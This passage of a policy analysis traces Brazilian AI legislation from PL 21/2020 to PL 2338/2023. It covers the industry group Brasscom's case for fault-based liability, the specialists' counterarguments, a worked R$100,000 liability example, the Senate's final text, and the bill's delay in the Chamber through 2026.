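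### The case for fault-based liability

If regulators intervene late, injured people depend more on compensation. Brasscom argued in its June paper that those who supply data for an AI system, or develop, sell, own or use it, each control only part of the process. It said liability should therefore fall on whoever caused the damage, in proportion to their part in it.

Brasscom then argued that a system that learns may cause harm nobody could have foreseen, even after every company involved took all the measures open to it. AI also often works inside a larger product or service, so a court must first establish whether the AI caused the damage. The association concluded that strict liability would make companies pay for events they could not foresee or control, and for damage that did not come from the AI. It therefore preferred fault-based liability, with the burden of proof reversed in "specific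 cases", which it did not define.

The argument about control is the strongest. A data supplier may not know that a bank will use its records to set credit limits, and it seems unfair to make the supplier pay for the whole of the bank's mistake. The argument about causation does not count against strict liability, because a claimant must prove under either rule that the defendant's activity caused the damage. Caitlin Mulholland, a law professor at the Pontifical Catholic University of Rio de Janeiro, said on 13 May that a strictly liable company can still avoid paying by showing that there is no causal link.

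An AI system's unpredictability is a reason to excuse a careful company from blame, but fault-based liability then leaves the loss with the injured person, who had even less control over the system.

### Gallindo's reading of the LGPD

In April Gallindo had proposed modeling the liability rule on article 42 of the LGPD, which covers damage from the processing of personal data. In his slides, he interpreted the article's opening words as fault-based. He supported this reading with a provision under which only controllers directly involved in the processing are jointly liable. A controller is the person or company that decides how to process the data. On this reading, liability still depends on fault, but a judge may reverse the burden of proof, so that the company has to prove it was not at fault. He therefore called the regime *responsabilidade subjetiva imprópria*, or "improper" fault-based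 liability.

Gallindo said that legal scholars and the Superior Court of Justice (STJ), Brazil's highest court for questions of federal law, accepted this type of liability, but he cited no author or judgment. Scholars disagree about article 42, which makes companies liable for damage caused by violating data protection law but does not mention fault. Some read the liability as fault-based and others as strict. Nelson Rosenvald, who spoke for the civil liability institute Iberc on 13 May, did not discuss the article but described a source of such confusion. He said that some Brazilian lawyers base fault-based liability on carelessness and others on the breach of a legal duty, so a court cannot know from the label alone what to look for.

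The model also makes the controllers directly involved jointly liable, so an injured person can claim the full amount from any one of them. Brasscom's June paper proposed dividing liability according to each party's participation. A law that followed article 42 closely would therefore have been less favourable to industry than the association's proposal.

### A loss of R$100,000

A hypothetical case shows how much the choice of rule matters. A bank's AI system wrongly freezes an account, and the account holder loses R$100,000. The data supplier is responsible for 20% of the loss, the developer for 30% and the bank for 50%. None of them was negligent, and the developer is insolvent.

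| Rule | Amount recovered | Explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Fault-based liability | R$0 | Nobody was at fault |
| Strict liability, limited to each share | R$70,000 | The supplier pays R$20,000 and the bank R$50,000 |
| Joint strict liability | R$100,000 | The account holder can claim everything from the bank |

If liability is limited to each company's share, the account holder loses R$30,000 because the developer is insolvent. With joint liability, the bank pays first and then seeks contributions from the others, so the solvent companies bear that loss. Reversing the burden of proof would help the account holder in the first case only if one of the three companies could not prove that it had taken proper care.

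Under PL 21/2020, the second rule would have let a consumer recover R$70,000, or possibly the full amount if a court gave priority to the Consumer Protection Code. A business that did not count as a consumer would normally have come under the first rule and recovered nothing, unless another law provided for strict liability.

That exception might have been wide, because a business could have argued that the bank's use of AI fell under the Civil Code's strict liability rule for risky activities. The bill did not specify whether that rule would override its preference for fault-based liability.

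### The opposing case and industry's reply

Four specialists in civil liability discussed the bill on 13 May, and all rejected its preference for fault-based liability. The panel included no defender of the rule, so their agreement does not show that every Brazilian specialist shared their view. But they gave reasons that Brasscom needed to answer.

Anderson Schreiber, a professor at the State University of Rio de Janeiro, said that if Brazilian law favored any liability rule for risky activities, it was strict liability. He also thought a single liability rule for AI was a mistake, much like a single rule for all uses of medical techniques. Mulholland stressed that fault would be hard to prove, because the victim would have to identify careless conduct inside a system that might be too opaque for anyone to explain its results.

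Rosenvald favoured strict liability because it lets the victim recover first and leaves the companies to argue about fault among themselves afterwards. He also disputed that companies need a fault rule as an incentive to be careful, saying a court could hold a company strictly liable and still reward exceptional care. This would preserve some incentive, but a reduced payment would again leave part of the loss with the victim unless someone else covered it.

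The specialists wanted the commission to leave liability out of the new law, rather than write in strict liability for all AI, because the Civil Code, the Consumer Protection Code and the constitution already provided rules. Brasscom also asked the commission to recognise existing civil law, but disagreed with the specialists about what that law required. It thought Congress should add a fault rule for AI to the existing framework, while the specialists thought such a rule would reduce protection that victims already had.

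Gisela Sampaio, a lawyer and professor, partly supported Brasscom's point about the different parties in the chain. She said a doctor who follows an AI recommendation should normally be liable only for fault, since the doctor makes the final decision and the Consumer Protection Code already has a special rule for independent professionals. If she had to choose one rule for developers and suppliers, she would choose strict liability.

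Silva and colleagues, of IRIS, made a similar distinction between companies and individuals. They argued that employees, researchers, programmers and users should be liable only for proven fault, although a court might reverse the burden of proof. Companies and institutions should compensate victims promptly and then recover money from others in the chain. Sparing companies, the group argued, would shift the cost of innovation to people who were already vulnerable.

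Brasscom's paper reached the commission four weeks after the panel. In it, the association replied that strict liability would burden the whole chain, create legal uncertainty and discourage investment in AI. The risk is real, especially for small developers, but Brasscom offered no estimate and wrote that there was no need to discuss the effects on investment. Mulholland had recalled similar warnings made in 1990 about the Consumer Protection Code, and said that product development had continued. One precedent cannot prove that AI development would also continue, since software that learns may cause less predictable losses than ordinary goods.

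Mulholland and Rosenvald also suggested compulsory insurance and collective compensation funds. If the developer in the invented case had suitable insurance, the account holder could recover the developer's R$30,000 share without making the bank pay it. Schreiber had long supported such schemes, but warned that Congress would first have to decide what kind of insurance to require, who would pay into a fund and who would manage it.

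## From PL 21/2020 to PL 2338/2023: what became of the industry's position

The commission of jurists sent its draft to the president of the Senate on 6 December 2022. The draft had 45 articles, compared with ten in PL 21/2020. Senado Federal's *Relatório Final* (2022) contains the draft, the commission's reasons for it, and a summary of hearings at which more than 50 people spoke for over 30 hours.

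Industry had warned that heavy duties would discourage investment. The jurists assumed that Brazil could both protect rights and develop the technology, and argued that a known supervisor and clear procedures would give companies legal certainty. They did not estimate the cost of the duties in their statement of reasons.

### Enforceable duties

The draft keeps a list of foundations and principles much like the one in PL 21/2020 and adds rights, duties and penalties. Anyone affected by an AI system could ask for an explanation of its result, and the company would have 15 days to answer, or 30 in complex cases. People could also contest a result that significantly affected them and ask for human review. This right would cover recommendations and predictions as well as decisions, so a retailer could no longer refuse a review on the grounds that a recruiter had approved the software's ranking.

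The jurists accepted part of what Brasscom had proposed on risk in June. The company that develops a system would make the first assessment of its risk, as Brasscom wanted. But article 17 lists 14 high-risk uses, including recruitment, credit scoring and medical diagnosis, and a supervisory authority could add others. The company would have to keep a record of its assessment even if it found the risk low. The authority could overrule the company's classification and punish a false or incomplete assessment.

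High-risk systems would need testing, automatic logs, measures against bias and a full impact assessment. The developer of the recruitment software that ranks women lower would have to record the results of tests for discrimination and share the assessment with the authority. The public would see less, because the published conclusions need only cover the system's purpose, the measures taken, the remaining risk and any participation by affected groups. An official with the full assessment could learn that the software put women at a disadvantage, while a rejected applicant might still not find out.

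Penalties range from a warning to a permanent ban on operating the system. Fines could reach 2% of a corporate group's Brazilian turnover, up to R$50 million per violation. The cap would reduce the maximum fine only for groups with a Brazilian turnover above R$2.5 billion.

The draft also bans a few uses, including systems that manipulate people into harming themselves and unjustified social scoring by the state. Police could use continuous remote biometric identification in public spaces only under a specific federal law and with a judge's authorisation. They could do so to prosecute crimes with a maximum sentence above two years, to look for victims or missing people, or to respond to a crime in progress. Two years is a low threshold. Coalizão Direitos na Rede had wanted a complete ban on facial recognition in public spaces.

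Even so, this part of the draft did more than PL 21/2020 to meet Gallindo's demand since 2021 that the law limit the state's use of AI. Public bodies would also have to hold a consultation before using a high-risk system and stop using it if they could not substantially reduce its risks.

### A central authority alongside the sector bodies

According to the hearing summary in Senado Federal, most speakers favoured sector-specific regulation. It quotes ten of them in support, including Gallindo, so "most" probably refers only to those who discussed the question. Some supporters of the sector model also wanted a body to coordinate the regulators and prevent conflicting rules.

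The jurists assigned coordination to a central regulator, a "competent authority" chosen by the federal executive, which would issue general rules, supervise compliance and impose the penalties. Existing agencies would keep their powers, and the authority would have to consult the relevant agency before changing the list of high-risk uses. Anvisa could continue to assess medical software, and the new authority would supervise recruitment software, which had no supervisor.

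This answered the objection that many companies have no sector regulator. It also partly answered industry's complaint about cost, because the executive could give the job to an existing body. But the draft does not require the authority to be independent of the government, even though the authority would supervise the government's own systems. The draft also does not specify who would prevail if the authority and an agency disagreed.

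Crisleine Yamaji of the banking federation Febraban had warned the jurists about duplicate supervision. A bank could indeed face penalties under both the AI law and banking rules, although the authority would have to consider earlier penalties for the same act when setting its own.

### Liability according to risk

The draft distinguishes between providers, who develop a system for the market or for their own services, and operators, who use it. For high-risk systems, both would be strictly liable, "to the extent of their participation" in the damage. For other systems, the law would presume the company was at fault unless it proved otherwise.

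Brasscom had asked for fault-based liability, with the burden of proof reversed in specific cases. The jurists rejected this for the most dangerous systems. For the rest, they came close to the "improper" fault-based liability that Gallindo had described in April, except that the burden would be reversed automatically, without depending on a judge. They also adopted Brasscom's idea of dividing liability according to each company's part in the damage.

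That division could have left some victims with less compensation than strict liability seems to promise. In the case of the wrongly frozen bank account, a business that lost R$100,000 could recover R$50,000 from the bank if a court treated the system as high-risk. It could not collect the developer's R$30,000 share because the developer is insolvent. The business would need another legal basis to claim the remaining R$20,000 from the data supplier, which is neither a provider nor an operator under the draft. A consumer could still use the Consumer Protection Code to seek the full amount from the bank. But the draft also requires full compensation, and a court might have read the words about participation as a rule for sharing the cost among the companies afterwards.

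### The Senate's version and the end of PL 21/2020

Rodrigo Pacheco, then president of the Senate, introduced the jurists' draft almost unchanged in 2023 as PL 2338/2023. As introduced, the bill therefore kept the commission's positions on duties, supervision and liability. In August the Senate joined it to the older AI bills, and a temporary committee took them up. The committee's rapporteur was Eduardo Gomes, who had questioned Gallindo about AI law in July 2021.

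Industry had further chances to influence the text. Senado Federal's *Projeto de Lei n° 21, de 2020*, the bill's official record, lists representatives of Google, Febraban and camara-e.net among the speakers at a hearing on 3 July 2024. A hearing on 4 September dealt with self-regulation and good practice. The record does not list Brasscom among the speakers at either hearing. Gomes presented several revised versions, and the committee approved the last on 5 December.

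Two days before that vote, Data Privacy Brasil endorsed the version Gomes had presented on 28 November. Its *Nota pública sobre votação do projeto de lei de Inteligência Artificial* (2024) described the text as seeking a balance between innovation and rights, but said it weakened protection for workers. The organisation was also very worried by the activity of powerful industry groups. Its support for a compromise it partly disliked suggests it feared a weaker text more than further delay.

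The full Senate passed the bill on 10 December 2024. The committee had received almost 200 amendments and voted after an agreement between the parties, according to Brasil de Fato (2024). The approved text still classifies systems by risk and imposes different duties on each class, so the Senate did not return to a purely principles-based approach.

Senators settled on a network of regulators to supervise AI. Congresso em Foco's *Senado deixa votação de projeto que regulamenta inteligência artificial para próxima semana* (2024) reported that the bill would create a National System for AI Regulation and Governance, coordinated by the ANPD, in which sector regulators would supervise AI in their own fields. This gave the sector regulators a larger role than the jurists' draft had, as industry wanted, but kept a central body to cover the gaps between them.

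The liability rules changed most. The Senate dropped the jurists' strict liability rule for high-risk systems and left liability for damage to be governed by the Consumer Protection Code, the Civil Code and other existing laws. A judge would reverse the burden of proof when the victim was in a weak position or when the way the system worked made proof excessively difficult. Industry avoided strict liability under a new rule, but did not get the preference for fault-based liability that PL 21/2020 had contained. The result is close to what the civil liability specialists had recommended in May 2022.

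When the Senate passed PL 2338/2023, it also declared PL 21/2020 *prejudicada*, or moot, and sent it to the archive that evening with six other AI bills. Senators never voted on the older bill separately, so they neither rejected nor amended the text that 413 deputies had approved in 2021. The Chamber's vote on that text does not count towards the new bill, which began in the Senate and needs the Chamber's approval.

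The new bill kept some of PL 21/2020. Human centrality, non-discrimination and transparency are still principles, and trade secrets still limit what companies must disclose. Codes of good practice also remained, but under the jurists' draft the authority could check whether a code complied with the law, and following one could count as evidence of good faith when the authority set a penalty.

The jurists narrowed PL 21/2020's copyright exception for AI training, mainly to research bodies, journalism, museums, archives and libraries. After the July 2024 hearing, where the singers Marisa Monte and Roberto Frejat spoke, the Senate added a right to payment for owners whose works companies use in commercial AI systems.

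### Brasscom after Gallindo

Gallindo left the presidency of Brasscom between December 2022 and October 2024, and Affonso Nina held the post by the later date. Gallindo's last known statements on AI regulation date from 2022, so Brasscom's later positions cannot be treated as his. Nina had sat on Brasscom's board and run several companies, according to *Affonso Nina*, a profile by SET, the Brazilian television engineering society.

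Under Nina, Brasscom presented its views to the Chamber on 10 June 2025. Its slides, *Conceitos de IA e Modelos de Regulação* (2025), repeat much of the earlier argument. The association still wanted a "dynamic and light" model without rigid rules that might become obsolete, and wanted the agencies to apply the law in their own sectors. It also asked lawmakers to examine the concept of risk more closely, including how likely each harm was, before classifying hypothetical uses.

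As in the 2019 charter, Brasscom made its firmest demands of the state, listing training, research, incentives for infrastructure and open public data as state obligations. For companies, it proposed an "ethical commitment" and robust governance, but did not specify who would check either.

Brasscom's clearest shift since 2019 was to stop treating broad regulation as premature. It described sector rules as following the guidelines of a "future legal framework" for AI. This was a limited concession, because the association had already backed PL 21/2020 in 2021 and accepted compulsory impact assessments for potentially high-risk systems in 2022. In its 2025 slides, Brasscom did not mention these assessments and asked for risk to be rethought before uses are classified, which could delay the duties that depend on classification.

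Brasscom also did not repeat its call for a fault rule. It asked Congress to leave matters such as copyright and consumer protection to existing laws, including the civil and criminal codes. Brasscom did not mention liability in the slides, but if the request covered it, the association was asking for roughly what the Senate had already approved. Consumers would then keep the protection of strict liability, which Brasscom had resisted in 2022 when it was proposed for the whole AI supply chain. The slides are short, so they are weak evidence that Brasscom had abandoned the fault rule.

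The slides also omit responsive regulation, the advisory council and limits on state surveillance, all of which Brasscom or Gallindo had raised by 2022. The absence of surveillance limits is the most striking, because Gallindo had argued for them to the Senate in both 2021 and 2022.

Brasscom urged deputies to look beyond Europe to Japan, India and South Korea. Japan's AI act, passed in May 2025, supports the case for a light law because it relies on cooperation and contains no fines. South Korea's general AI law, passed in December 2024, supports that case less, since it imposes duties on high-impact systems and allows fines, though much smaller ones than Europe's.

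The association also cited the European Union's review of its own rules as a warning that regulation can obstruct technology. In the newspaper *Folha de S.Paulo* in July 2025, Bioni, Mendes and Almeida (2025) called the claim that "to regulate is to kill innovation" a fallacious prophecy and wrote that the Brazilian bill aimed to encourage responsible innovation.

Two of the three were defending work they had helped write. Bruno Bioni, the founding director of Data Privacy Brasil, had been one of the jurists, and Laura Schertel Mendes had been the commission's rapporteur. Virgílio Almeida, a former government secretary for information technology policy, had told the jurists in 2022 that staffing a new AI agency would be very difficult and suggested using existing ones. His support for the bill shows that someone can prefer existing agencies and still support enforceable duties. However, the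 bill's aims were not evidence of its effects, and neither side had evidence from a comparable Brazilian AI law.

### The bill in the Chamber

The Senate sent PL 2338/2023 to the Chamber on 17 March 2025, according to Senado Federal's *Projeto de Lei n° 2338, de 2023*. Hugo Motta, the Chamber's president, set up a special committee and chose Deputy Aguinaldo Ribeiro, who had handled the tax reform, as rapporteur. Ribeiro writes the report on which the committee will vote. Congresso em Foco reported that the chair would go to Luísa Canziani, who in 2021 had rewritten PL 21/2020, the bill's predecessor.

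The committee planned hearings from June to September 2025, with speakers grouped to allow "balanced debates" (Câmara dos Deputados, *Plano de Trabalho*, 2025). It was still holding seminars on 24 November, when it met in Fortaleza (Carneiro and Fernandes, *Informação Técnica*). On 9 June 2026 Motta ruled out a vote that week. He said Ribeiro's report was unfinished, other business was blocking the agenda, and the Chamber needed to talk to the Senate first (Lins, *Motta adia votação da regulamentação da IA e aguarda acordo com Senado*, 2026). The Senate would have to vote on any amendments the Chamber made.

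By July Congress had postponed the vote until after the October elections. Startupi's *Congresso adia fechamento do Marco Legal e IA habitará no limbo legal* (2026) noted that companies meanwhile faced immediate and severe requirements from the electoral court. The court, a specialised body, had thus regulated AI in its own field before Congress passed a general law. Brasscom favours this division of labour, although the court did not wait for the technology to mature.

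Ribeiro was still rapporteur in late August, according to PB Agora's *Aguinaldo defende protagonismo do Brasil na nova economia digital* (2026). Senado Notícias' *Descartada em encontro de EUA e China, regulação da IA é analisada* (2026) reported that on 1 October the bill was still under discussion in the Chamber, with 37 other proposals attached. Its status appears to have been unchanged in early December 2026, with no sign of a committee report, a vote or a new text for Brasscom to respond to.
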